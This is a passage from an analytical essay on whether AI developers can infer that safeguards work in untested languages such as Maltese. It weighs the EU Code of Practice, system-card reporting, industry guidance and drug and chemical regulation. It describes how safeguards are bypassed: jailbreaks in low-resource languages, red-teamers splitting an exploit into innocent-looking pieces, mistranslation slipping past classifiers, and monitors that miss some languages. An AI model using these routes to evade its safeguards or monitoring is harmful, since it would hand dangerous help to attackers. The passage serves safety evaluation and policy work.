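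The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets general standards for evidence but does not mention natural languages. It calls for evaluations in every relevant "modality", but a modality is a form of content such as text, images or audio, so Arabic text and Maltese text belong to the same one.

One of these standards is external validity (Appendix 3.1), which the glossary defines as ensuring that a test's results can serve as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. Developers can demonstrate it by documenting how the test differs from the real world and how diverse the test conditions were. The Code thus calls for developers to draw inferences from their tests, because no test covers everything. But a developer with results in seven languages would have to acknowledge that its users write in many more and explain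 why the results are still a good proxy for the others, which amounts to defending premise 3 of the generalization argument.

Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do. Testers must at least match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being tested. Anyone who wants help with a weapon can use translation software, so testers who write only in English fall short of what even an unskilled attacker can do. A red team that is free to use any language and tries many of them would match such an attacker, so the requirement can be met without a separate test in each language.

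The breadth and depth of safeguard tests must also match how much the developer relies on the safeguards (Appendix 3.3). A developer that argues its model lacks the biological knowledge to help anyone build a weapon isn't relying on refusals, so it has little need to test them in Maltese. If the model has enough biological knowledge to be dangerous, the developer's conclusion depends entirely on the safeguards, which have to work in every language the model can use. The developer could reduce this dependence by giving only vetted users access to the model, one of the Code's examples of safety measures.

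The developer must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and include a safety margin in that decision (Measure 4.1). The margin must reflect uncertainty about the assessment, and the Code gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example of what to consider. For a developer that predicts how its safeguards will perform in untested languages, this would mean checking how accurate its earlier predictions were.

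Suppose the developer accepts a failure rate of up to 5% and predicts 2% for Maltese. If its earlier predictions for new languages were never more than 2 percentage points too low, adding a 2-point margin brings the estimate to 4%, which is acceptable. If some were 6 points too low, a 6-point margin brings it to 8%, and the developer needs better evidence or stronger safeguards. A developer that has never checked a prediction has no basis for choosing a margin.

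The developer submits its reasoning to the AI Office in a Model Report, which is similar to a safety case. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In the Maltese case, one such condition might be that a new version writes much better Maltese, or that somebody publishes a jailbreak that works in Maltese. Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report if such a condition occurs, or if new developments materially undermine the external validity of its tests.

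These duties work only if the developer writes its inference down. If the developer reports that the safeguards work "for all users" without mentioning languages, the Office has no condition to watch for. Since the Code doesn't require a list of tested languages, an official may have to work out from the test descriptions that Maltese is missing.

### The proposal to report by language

Researchers had suggested a more explicit rule before the Code was written. In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) tested five leading models of the time in all 24 official EU languages. They translated 100 harmful and 100 harmless English prompts with Google Translate and had GPT-4o mini classify each answer as accepting the request, rejecting it or unclear. They then examined whether the results depended on each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection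 of web pages.

GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 accepted harmful requests significantly more often in languages with less text. Assuming the formula uses natural logarithms, a hundredfold drop in a language's share of the text doubled GPT-4o's odds of accepting a harmful request and multiplied Mistral's by 2.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B showed no significant relationship. Claude and Gemini accepted so few harmful requests that the test may have missed one. The estimated effect for both was two thirds as large as GPT-4o's. None of the five models rejected harmless requests significantly more often in languages with less text.

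The test had the usual weaknesses of machine translation and automatic grading. Kanepajs and colleagues checked the 19 harmful prompts accepted in Latvian and found that translation had made two of them harmless. All five models are now obsolete, so the results don't show which languages are weak today. Newer tests cover fewer official languages. M-ALERT includes five, and the joint exercise led by Singapore included only English and French.

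The study is still useful as evidence of cost. Sending 24,000 requests to the five models cost $134.54, or about half a cent each, so a developer can't plausibly claim that a crude test in all 24 languages is too expensive. Native speakers and subject experts cost far more, but the developer could use them only for languages where the crude test finds problems or produces answers that software can't grade reliably.

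Kanepajs and colleagues proposed that developers of models with systemic risk report how capable their models are in the EU's 24 official languages and how vulnerable they are to jailbreaks in all languages, since an attacker need not use an official one. They advised against requiring a particular score at first because there was no authoritative test. They expected published results to encourage developers to compete on safety in smaller languages. They also warned that such rules could lead to "checkbox compliance", with developers completing the required tests without making their models safer.

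Part of the case for testing each language rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on the grounds of language (Article 21) and requires the EU to respect linguistic diversity (Article 22). On this argument, safeguards that protect French speakers but fail Maltese speakers could violate Article 21. The argument is stronger against public authorities than against developers, because the Charter applies mainly to EU institutions and to member states when they implement EU law. The Charter gives the Commission a reason to ask about Maltese, but a court might not find that it requires a company to test safeguards in Maltese.

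### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (2022) sets language-related requirements for very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks of their services, taking into account regional and linguistic aspects, including those specific to one member state. Article 42 requires them to report how many content moderators they have for each official language and how accurate their automated moderation is in each.

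This could suggest that the EU chose not to require evidence by language for AI models. The AI Act came two years after the Digital Services Act, and the Code's drafters could have copied the earlier law's wording. But general duties can cover a case without naming it. The Code doesn't name role-play either, and that doesn't mean developers may ignore jailbreaks that use it.

Article 34 does not require testing. A platform could take Maltese into account by using its experience in other languages to estimate the risk. The reporting duty in Article 42 goes further, because to report how accurate its automated moderation is in Maltese, a platform must either measure the accuracy or make an estimate that it would have to defend.

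The two laws overlap when a large platform has a built-in chatbot. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act over Grok, after manipulated sexually explicit images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security. A model built into such a platform may therefore fall under the duty to consider languages, even though the same model sold directly to businesses would not.

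### The rule on "similarly safe" models

Appendix 2 of the Code lets developers replace some tests with inference from one model to another, rather than across languages. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, explains the purpose using Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the two smaller models, it has little left to do for them.

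The developer first needs a safe reference model, which must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

1. The model has gone through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report, or it was on the market before the chapter was published.
2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
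3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The second half of the first condition is surprisingly lenient because it lets a model that was on sale before July 2025 serve as a reference even if it never went through the Code's assessment. Time on the market then counts in place of a test, much as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying did, although the third condition still excludes models with known problems.

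The new model must also meet three conditions. First, the developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. Third, there is no known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reason to think that the risk is higher. Where information is incomplete or measurements are uncertain, the developer must add a wide enough safety margin.

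If a model qualifies, its developer is exempt from several duties, including having independent outside experts evaluate the model. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

Even a comparison between models can leave out languages under this rule. Suppose an old and a new model both score 85% on a biology benchmark in English, but in Maltese the old model scores 30% and the new one 70%. If the developer runs the benchmark only in English, the new model appears no more capable, although it could give a Maltese-speaking attacker much better help. The third condition excludes the new model if the developer knows about the improvement. But the condition refers to "known" differences, so a developer that has never tested its models in Maltese may not notice a problem.

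### Whether the same logic extends to languages

The rule does not apply directly, because it compares two models and Maltese is not a model. But a developer could argue that the reasoning is the same, with Arabic as the safe reference and Maltese as the similarly safe language. The conditions would translate roughly as follows:

| Condition for a new model | Equivalent for a new language | Maltese, with Arabic as the reference |
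|---|---|---|
| The reference has passed a full assessment | The safeguards have passed sound tests in the reference language | Met, if native speakers checked the Arabic results |
| No materially different way for the risk to arise | No new harms, uses or attackers | Plausible for biological weapons, doubtful for fraud or harassment |
| Benchmark scores no higher | The model is no more capable in the new language | Probably met, but requires a capability test in Maltese |
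| No known difference that raises the risk | The safeguards are no weaker in the new language | Not met: Maltese has less training text and a different script |

The third row works differently for languages. A less capable model with the same safeguards is usually no more dangerous than the reference. But a single model's refusals may be weaker in the very languages in which it is less capable, so a low capability score in Maltese is reassuring only if it is low enough to show that the model's help would be useless.

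The best argument for extending the rule is that two languages in one model have more in common than two models do. Arabic and Maltese requests go through the same network, while Opus and Haiku are different networks. If the Code allows an inference from Opus to Haiku, it seems odd to reject every inference from Spanish to Portuguese within Opus.

The principle of proportionality also favours inference. The introduction to the European Commission's Code states that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk and that developers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. It also supports methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. The EU has 24 official languages, and every developer must consider four systemic risks. Some of the necessary experts are scarce, such as microbiologists who read Maltese. Requiring expert tests of every risk in every language would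 use up resources that could do more good elsewhere.

However, the rule for models spares a developer from repeating an assessment it has already completed. A model's risks include those from its behavior in Maltese, so a first assessment that leaves out Maltese is incomplete. If the developer then uses each model as the reference for the next, it could release several generations without anyone testing them in Maltese.

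The Code also refers to the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that the available data are not yet sufficient to assess fully. The risk that safeguards fail in languages with little text fits this description well. But under the Code, the principle means only that developers should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks, so it provides limited support for a duty to test. Attackers' access to translation is a better argument, because Appendix 3.2 specifically requires testers to match what attackers can do.

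Proportionality can also favour testing. If scrutiny should increase with risk, help with biological weapons should receive the most, and a crude test in 24 languages is a small burden relative to that risk. The Code also requires state-of-the-art evaluations, which it defines as going beyond accepted best practice. The Frontier Model Forum already recommends multilingual tests for weapons and cyber risks. As such tests become more common, developers will find it harder to call an English-only evaluation state of the art.

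The more convincing reading is that the Code allows inference from one language to another under conditions about as strict as those for inference from one model to another. A developer with sound results in Spanish, French and Italian might meet these conditions for Portuguese, but it would not meet them for Maltese, because it already knows of differences that could weaken its safeguards. For biological weapons and large cyberattacks, it should in any case let its red team search many languages for the one in which its safeguards are weakest. The AI Office could settle the question by asking developers to list in each Model Report the languages they have tested.

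### Rules outside the EU

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, listing the languages the model supports. The law does not require them to test safeguards in each of these languages, and a developer could leave Maltese off the list even if its model answers in Maltese. Singapore's guidance on testing AI applications is voluntary, but its AI Safety Institute led the joint exercise in ten languages, so it has practical experience with testing that neither EU nor Californian law explicitly requires.

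## What AI developers test and report

The EU's Code of Practice doesn't require developers to list the languages they test in, so outsiders depend on what developers choose to disclose. Most of this information appears in system cards, the reports developers publish with new models describing their tests and results. Anthropic and OpenAI run some safety tests in several languages, but their cards rarely give results for individual languages.

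### Languages in the safety tests

In August 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1, a small update of Claude Opus 4, with single harmful requests in English only. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) gives a harmless response rate of 98.76%, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. Anthropic ran this abridged test to verify that the model's "risk profile" had stayed the same. That conclusion applies to all users, including those who write in languages the test left out.

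Inferring from English results that other languages are safe is fairly reasonable for a small update, since a change that leaves English refusals intact will probably not ruin Arabic ones. It is less reasonable to infer that refusals improved in every language. For example, when Miao and colleagues gave a model safety training, it improved far more in Korean than in Bengali.

By April 2026, Anthropic was testing more widely. For Claude Mythos Preview, it reported only small differences across seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It has used the same seven for later models. They belong to four language families and use six scripts, but all of them have plentiful text, so the results are little guide to languages with less. Only English and French are official EU languages, so a claim about the whole EU based on these tests would rest on inference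 for the other 22.

OpenAI discloses less about languages. Its 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes two sets of harmful requests that "cover multiple languages". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests based on difficult conversations from real use, but doesn't name any languages for them. Such tests can include whatever people write to ChatGPT, which is an advantage over translated prompts. But OpenAI built them around cases in which its models had responded badly, and those cases had to be detected first. If OpenAI's monitoring works poorly in a language, the tests are less likely to include failures in that language.

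| Model | Date | Languages | Safety test | How the main results are given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Several | Single requests and conversations | By type of harm |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | English | Single requests | English only |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Russian | Single requests | By language |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | The same seven | Single requests | Average |
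| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | The same seven | Single requests | Average |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | The same seven | Single requests | Average |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | None named | Safeguards against cyberattacks | By task or tester |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | None named | Difficult conversations and jailbreaks | By type of harm |

### What an average can hide

For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% on its own chat site. Each figure is an average over seven languages and 16 subjects, such as illegal drugs and targeted violence. If every combination has the same number of prompts, the average limits how bad any one language can be. The limit is reached when all the harmful answers are in that language:

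| Setting | Average rate of harmful answers | Highest possible rate in one language | Highest possible rate for one subject in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 5.33% | 37% | 100% |
| Anthropic's chat site | 0.47% | 3.3% | 53% |

The chat-site average is therefore reassuring about all seven languages, but it is still consistent with the model answering half the harmful requests about drugs in Hindi. Such extremes are unlikely, especially since the languages differed little for Mythos Preview. But a business that builds on the model without Anthropic's system prompt can't tell from the average whether the rate for its Hindi-speaking users is 5% or 20%. The published margin of error (0.73 percentage points in the first row) doesn't show how much the languages differ, because it measures only the uncertainty of the average.

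Sometimes a reader needs only the average across languages. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model responded safely to 100% of single harmful requests about child safety in "all tested languages", so no tested language scored lower than the others.

A perfect score can also mean that a test is too easy. Anthropic also runs a harder test, in which another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers a long conversation towards something harmful. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout 86% of the conversations about child safety and 69% of those about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic doesn't mention languages when reporting these results, so it is unclear whether the test covers any besides English. This matters because Marx and Dunaiski found that models which refused most single requests in African languages often complied over a conversation.

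Anthropic ran the tests in each of the seven languages, so it must have separate results for them. The table in the Opus 4.8 card has only averages, although its caption refers to the best rate "for each language", and adding the separate results would take seven more rows.

Those rows would also help readers judge the grading. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic replaced the model that grades the answers because the old one had sometimes graded moderate violations as harmless. LLM judges are less reliable in some languages than in others, so the change may have affected the seven languages unequally, which readers can't tell from an average.

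### Tests for weapons and cyberattacks

The seven-language test measures how the model responds with Anthropic's classifiers and monitoring switched off. Fable depends on those classifiers to prevent misuse for cyberattacks, and Anthropic tests them separately. The classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in one test. Two outside firms, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, together sent more than 13,000 requests and found no universal jailbreak and no output that could be used directly as a weapon. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan tried to get useful information on 200 subjects and succeeded with two, neither among the 100 clearly harmful ones. Anthropic doesn't say which languages any of these tests used.

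Language may matter less here, because much of a cyberattack is computer code, which is the same whatever language the attacker speaks. But the classifiers also respond to what the user says the code is for. When Trajectory Labs' testers stated their objective, the safeguards blocked the request. The testers made progress only by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces, and even then they needed a second, weaker model to finish an exploit. If the classifiers work less well in Maltese, an attacker might be able to state the objective openly in Maltese and avoid those extra steps.

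One of the cyber tests would probably miss such a weakness. To check how well the classifiers block searches for software flaws, Anthropic sampled real traffic using its monitoring probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal representations. If the probes don't detect such requests in some language, the sample contains none of them, and the test measures only how well the classifiers handle requests that the probes have already caught.

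GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, so it also depends heavily on its safeguards. OpenAI tested the model's resistance to jailbreaks on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so the test shows whether the training carries over to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI could test languages the same way, by leaving one out of the safety training and then measuring how well the model resists attacks in it.

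OpenAI's method of scoring longer attacks would also suit tests across languages. If an attacker gets ten attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Similarly, a request would count as safe only if the model handled it safely in every language. A model that handles 98% of requests safely in each of 24 languages could score as low as 52% if it failed on different requests in each language, or as high as 98% if it always failed on the same ones. Unlike an average, this score would show how much an attacker gains by switching languages.

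### Capability tests in more languages

Anthropic tests its models' knowledge in many more languages than it uses to test their safety. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on GMMLU, a set of knowledge questions in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. It averaged 93.0% on MILU, which covers English and ten Indian languages.

These scores make it hard for Anthropic to argue that the model is too weak in most of the 42 languages to help an attacker, though they are not evidence of safety. With an average of 94.0%, at most five languages could have scored below 50%, and probably fewer did, since no language is likely to score 100%. The model therefore understands most of the languages well, including some with little text. Anthropic's safety test covers only seven languages, so it leaves out at least 35 of the 42.

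A low score on an English test of dangerous capabilities doesn't rule out danger in other languages. The Frontier Model Forum warns that English-only tests may miss what a model can do with knowledge available mainly in other languages.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a classifier with downloadable weights that labels content according to a policy the user supplies. When OpenAI released it, the company tested its multilingual performance on a professionally translated knowledge test in 14 languages, where it matched gpt-oss, the general model it is based on. The test measures capability rather than safety, and OpenAI noted that it doesn't directly assess how well the model classifies content.

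A model's performance on a multilingual knowledge test can differ greatly from its performance as a classifier. In tests by Abdullahi and colleagues, gpt-oss-safeguard did far worse when all the text was in an African language than when it was all in English, perhaps partly because of machine translation. A business that took the knowledge test as proof that the classifier works in many languages could have been badly mistaken.

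### Earlier models as evidence for new ones

Developers don't repeat every test for every model. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied to Opus 4.1 required a full assessment of catastrophic risks only for a "notably more capable" model. Anthropic defined this as at least four times the effective compute (a measure of training that also counts better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, though Anthropic ran some automated tests anyway.

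Neither condition depends on language, so a developer could make a model much better at Maltese, for a tiny fraction of the original training cost, without having to repeat the full assessment.

Anthropic makes a similar inference between models of different sizes. On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarizes its system cards, Anthropic (2026) says that Claude Opus 5.5 does not reach its higher thresholds for weapons or autonomy. It adds that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable on most tests, "so the same conclusion applies". This inference is sound if the less capable model is weaker at everything relevant. But according to the summary for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the three, that model predicted properties of RNA sequences better than the larger Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in one part of a test, although it had trouble using the predictions. A small model could likewise be unusually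 good in one language.

Refusals can also get worse from one model to the next. In the seven languages, Mythos 5 gave harmful answers to 2.91% of single requests without a system prompt, and its successor, Fable 5.1, to 5.33%. Anthropic says that its grading is deliberately strict and that many of the failures were attempts to make drug use safer. Still, the rate rose in languages Anthropic tests, and there is even less reason to assume that a new model will refuse at least as reliably as its predecessor in untested languages.

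Inferring performance from earlier tests is more convincing when a developer reuses the same classifier. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 with the same automated filters against biological and chemical weapons that it had used for Opus 5. If it had measured how well the filters detect harmful requests in Maltese, that result would largely apply to the new models. Results for detecting harmful answers would apply less well, because a new model may write differently. Testing a shared filter thoroughly in many languages could therefore take less work than testing every model.

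Developers release new models so often that it is hard for them to avoid reusing some results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out on 9 November, ten weeks after the card for version 5.1. It gives Fable's strong safeguards as the reason the model can be available to everyone, so that decision depends on how well those safeguards work in all the languages people use. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists several addenda to cards, including one for GPT-6.1 Terra that supplements the card for Astra. When a developer carries over a language result from an earlier card, the addendum should name the model that was tested.

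### How a safety framework would treat a weak language

Anthropic's framework for rating jailbreaks shows how a developer could take languages into account without a separate rule. Anthropic rates a jailbreak's severity on four scales, none of which mentions language. A language in which the safeguards are weak would nevertheless rate highly on most of them:

| Scale | What it measures | A language with weak safeguards |
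|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much the method adds to what attackers can already do | High if the model understands the language well |
| Breadth | How many different tasks it works for | Potentially high, since any request can be translated |
| Ease of weaponization | How little human effort it takes to turn it into an attack | High where translation software is good |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can find it | High, since researchers have publicized the method since 2023 |

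By Anthropic's own standards, a failure across a whole language could be among the most serious jailbreaks. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Fable 5.1 when it published the card. That result is meaningful for the kinds of attack its testers tried, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it covers language-wide failures without knowing which languages the testers used.

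### What the industry recommends

The Frontier Model Forum, to which both Anthropic and OpenAI belong, proposed a more systematic approach in July 2026. Its brief concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Because no developer can test more than 7,000 languages in depth, it suggests three tiers:

| Tier | Languages | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, variety of families and scripts, and available resources | Full |
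| 2 | Additional languages | Basic |
| 3 | Languages with little text | A minimum safety floor and targeted research |

Maltese would probably fall into the third tier. The brief doesn't define the safety floor or explain how to measure it, so it is unclear how much protection Maltese speakers would get. Choosing languages partly by available resources makes sense for serving customers, but it is risky for stopping attackers because it favours the languages in which safeguards tend to work best.

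The Forum recognizes this problem and recommends testing for jailbreaks in more languages, because attackers can use any language, even one that few customers write in. A developer could follow this advice by running full tests in, say, ten languages while its red team searches for weak spots in a hundred.

The brief also recommends that developers validate LLM judges separately for each language, report how often the graders disagreed, and break results down by language, type of harm and method of attack instead of giving a single score. Eight weeks later, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gave one average for its seven languages. The brief is about weapons and cyber risks, so the card's reporting on everyday harms doesn't strictly conflict with it, but the card names no languages for cyber risks.

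For dangerous capabilities, the Forum prefers measuring uplift to measuring refusals. Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, for instance with a search engine. The Forum recommends a separate baseline for each language. A model might add more for someone who reads only Maltese, because less technical material is available in Maltese. Translation software narrows that difference, so the baseline should include it.

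Public commitments are less specific. According to the Forum, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, recognize the need for better multilingual capabilities and for tests in under-represented languages and cultures. This is weaker than a promise to test particular languages by a certain date.

Shared benchmarks could save developers from building their own tests, but they are also adding languages slowly. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 types of harm in English, French and Chinese. MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. Those eight languages include only two official EU languages, English and French, the same two as in Anthropic's tests.

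### Reasons for limited coverage

The Frontier Model Forum gives several reasons why developers test so few languages. Suitable test material for weapons and cyber risks is scarce outside English, so developers have to translate material, generate it with software or pay experts to write it. Few people have both the necessary scientific knowledge and fluency in the language. Dangerous or disturbing material can also harm the people who annotate it. Because prompts leak into training data, developers have to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly, in every language.

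These are good reasons not to run expert tests on biological weapons in hundreds of languages, but much weaker reasons to leave languages out of tests on everyday harms. Kanepajs and colleagues showed that a crude test in all 24 official EU languages costs very little.

Secrecy is a better reason to withhold the prompts than to withhold the results. The Forum proposes publishing the methods and overall results while keeping sensitive items private. Developers increasingly keep weapons tests private, so a developer whose card names no languages may have tested in languages other than English, but outsiders have no evidence that it did.

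Publishing results by language could show attackers which language to use. This is a reasonable concern for weapons, where the developer could give the full results to the EU's AI Office and publish only the number of languages tested and the worst score. For everyday harms, attackers can run the same cheap test themselves, so withholding the scores mainly keeps customers and independent researchers from seeing them.

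## When inference can stand in for a test: conditions and a worked case

Regulators of chemicals and medicines already let companies replace some tests with inference. A company may skip an animal test of one chemical because a similar chemical has already been tested, sell a medicine in Japan based on American trials, or get a medicine approved for children based partly on results from adults. Each permission has conditions, and a developer that wants to infer a model's behavior in Maltese from tests in Arabic can check its argument against them.

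### Read-across between chemicals

The EU's REACH law requires companies that make or import chemicals to report their hazards. A company may predict a hazard of one chemical from tests of a similar one, which toxicologists call read-across. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2021/979* sets the current conditions for this. The chemicals must have similar structures, for instance because the body breaks them down into similar products. The prediction must be adequate for assessing the risk and cover the main things the skipped test would have measured. The company must also summarize the original studies, explain why the prediction should hold and supply evidence for that explanation.

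The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) reviews these arguments. Its *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)* (2017) treats a similar structure as necessary but not sufficient. The company needs a hypothesis that links the shared parts of the structure to the hazard and explains why the differences don't matter. If it argues that the body turns both chemicals into the same compound, it must also show that nothing else in either chemical affects the result.

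By this standard, "Maltese descends from Arabic" only describes a similarity. A hypothesis would be that the model's refusals depend on the meaning of a request, and that Maltese's Latin script and Italian vocabulary don't make the model worse at detecting that meaning. The developer would need evidence for both parts.

ECHA also accepts a worst-case argument, in which the company has reason to expect a stronger effect from the tested chemical than from the untested one. A developer could likewise test a language in which it expects weaker safeguards than in Maltese, such as one that the model understands about as well but that had less safety training. This would also help with the problem of extrapolation. REACH describes read-across as interpolation within a group, but a developer whose seven languages all have plentiful text is extrapolating beyond its group when it argues about Maltese.

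ECHA judges each required hazard separately. *Toward Good Read-Across Practice (GRAP) Guidance* examined 388 proposals for new tests, of which 81 involved read-across, and ECHA approved 50 of the 81 at least in part. In one case, ECHA let a company use a similar chemical for a 90-day test in mammals but rejected the same substitution for an earthworm test. In many of its approvals, ECHA reminded the company that it was approving only the testing plan and that the company had to reconsider the prediction once it had the data.

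*Read-Across for Toxicological Data Gap Filling* (2026) notes that regulators have not accepted a significant proportion of read-across submissions. In *Mechanistic read-across comes of age*, Hartung and Rovida (2025) explain that ECHA often asks for new data, including animal data, when key evidence is missing. A company with a poor argument may therefore still have to run the test it hoped to avoid.

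### Medicines in new regions and for children

Medicines can work differently in different populations. One class of blood-pressure drugs, for example, lowers blood pressure less in Black patients. ICH's *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), a guideline that regulators in the EU, Japan and the United States agreed on, explains when a company can use foreign trials instead of repeating them.

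The company first needs sound foreign trials and data on how people like those in the new region absorb and process the medicine. Regulators then consider how sensitive the medicine is to ethnic differences. A medicine that works over a wide range of doses is less sensitive, because small differences between people matter little. One that people are likely to misuse, such as a tranquillizer, is more sensitive. The guideline's list of factors covers culture as well as biology, and includes language.

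If the medicine is insensitive and medical practice is similar in both regions, the company may need no new trial. Otherwise it may have to run a bridging study, usually a single trial in the new region that checks whether the foreign results carry over. If they do, regulators can accept the rest of the foreign data. If the medicine works equally well at a different dose, the company can often adjust the dose. If the study fails to confirm that the medicine is safe and effective, the company has to run more trials. For safeguards, the counterpart of a new dose is a new threshold, like the one Aziz and colleagues set for each low-resource language using 64 examples.

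EMA's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024) treats similarity between adults and children as a matter of degree. A drug company compares the disease, the way the medicine works and the response to treatment, then lists what it doesn't know and plans studies to fill those gaps. Similarity can vary within one disease. Many causes of heart failure differ between adults and children, but dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle stretches and weakens, is similar enough for extrapolation.

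Regulators long considered it unacceptable to extrapolate safety from adults to children. The guideline now permits it, but a company may have to collect long-term data after approval. Corticosteroids, for example, can slow a child's growth, which no adult trial would reveal.

The three sets of rules have much in common:

| | Chemicals | Medicines in a new region | Medicines for children |
|---|---|---|---|
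| Hypothesis | A shared structure causes the same effect | Ethnic differences will not change the medicine's effect | Disease, drug action and response are similar enough |
| Data from the target | Its composition, plus support for the hypothesis | How similar people process the medicine, often plus a bridging study | Often blood levels, sometimes a full trial, rarely nothing new |
| Separate judgements | Each required hazard | Benefit, safety and dose | Benefit and safety |
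| Follow-up | The company rechecks the prediction when data arrive | More trials if the bridging study fails | Safety data after approval where gaps remain |

The developer's argument from Arabic meets none of the four conditions. It lacks a tested hypothesis, data from Maltese, separate judgements for self-harm and weapons, and a plan for finding out after release whether the argument was wrong.

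### The pulse oximeter

Having some data from the target group is not enough if those data are only reported as part of an average. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment can affect the reading. Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oximeter readings with blood tests from the same patients. When the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring 92% to 96% at one university hospital, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. In a larger group from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

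Manufacturers had tested their devices on people with dark skin, but only on a few. American guidance from 2013 recommended at least ten volunteers, including at least two with dark skin (or 15% of the group, if that was more). It judged accuracy across the whole group, with a typical error of up to about 3 percentage points. Suppose the typical error is 2 points for eight light-skinned volunteers and 5 points for two dark-skinned ones. The combined error is then

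√((8 × 2² + 2 × 5²) / 10) ≈ 2.9 points

and the device passes. (The two error figures are invented.) A developer could make the same mistake by adding 50 Maltese prompts to a test with thousands in other languages and reporting one score. EMA's guideline warns about this: if a pooled analysis contains too little data from children, the adult data dominate and the company may not detect a difference.

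### Where the comparison with languages breaks down

Regulators accept inference partly because the tests it replaces do harm. Read-across spares animals from testing, and extrapolation from adults spares children from unnecessary trials. The only harm in asking a chatbot a few hundred questions in Maltese is the strain on people who read disturbing answers. The developer therefore has less excuse for skipping the test, except when it covers weapons, because suitable experts are scarce and test material could leak.

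Drug companies can also measure an intermediate step between the dose and its effect, such as the amount of medicine in the blood. If a child has the same disease and the same blood level as an adult, the medicine will probably work similarly. The closest counterpart for language models is a harm score taken from inside the model. On one such score, Yoruba looked safer than German, even though the model complied far more often in Yoruba.

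Chemicals and diseases change slowly, whereas a developer may replace its model within weeks. The rules for chemicals and medicines are also a better model for harms to ordinary users than for deliberate misuse. If a safeguard fails on 1% of requests, attackers can look for those requests, but patients don't try to be among the 1% whom a medicine harms.

### Translating messages before checking them

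A developer can also change the system so that less depends on the inference. For example, the developer can translate each message into English and run an English classifier on the translation. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites experiments by Bell and colleagues (2025) in which this worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. Those experiments concerned toxic language, so the result may not hold for requests for dangerous information.

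The weak point is the translation. If the software turns a request to hot-wire a car into a question about warming one up, as happened in MultiJail's Bengali version, the classifier will let it through. The model receives the original request, so it may interpret it correctly and answer it.

The developer can close this gap by having the model, too, read only the translation. The model then answers the innocent question about warming up a car, and software translates the answer back. A mistranslated request usually yields a useless answer, which is what the developer wants when the user is an attacker. Maltese requests also go through the same model and classifiers as English ones, so the developer no longer has to assume that the safeguards work in Maltese, though it does have to show that every relevant message goes through translation.

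The arrangement is worse for users who need help. If the software translates an indirect remark about suicide as small talk, neither the classifier nor the model will detect the danger. Translating everything twice also slows the chatbot, makes its Maltese stiffer and may send private messages through another company's service.

### Multilingual classifiers

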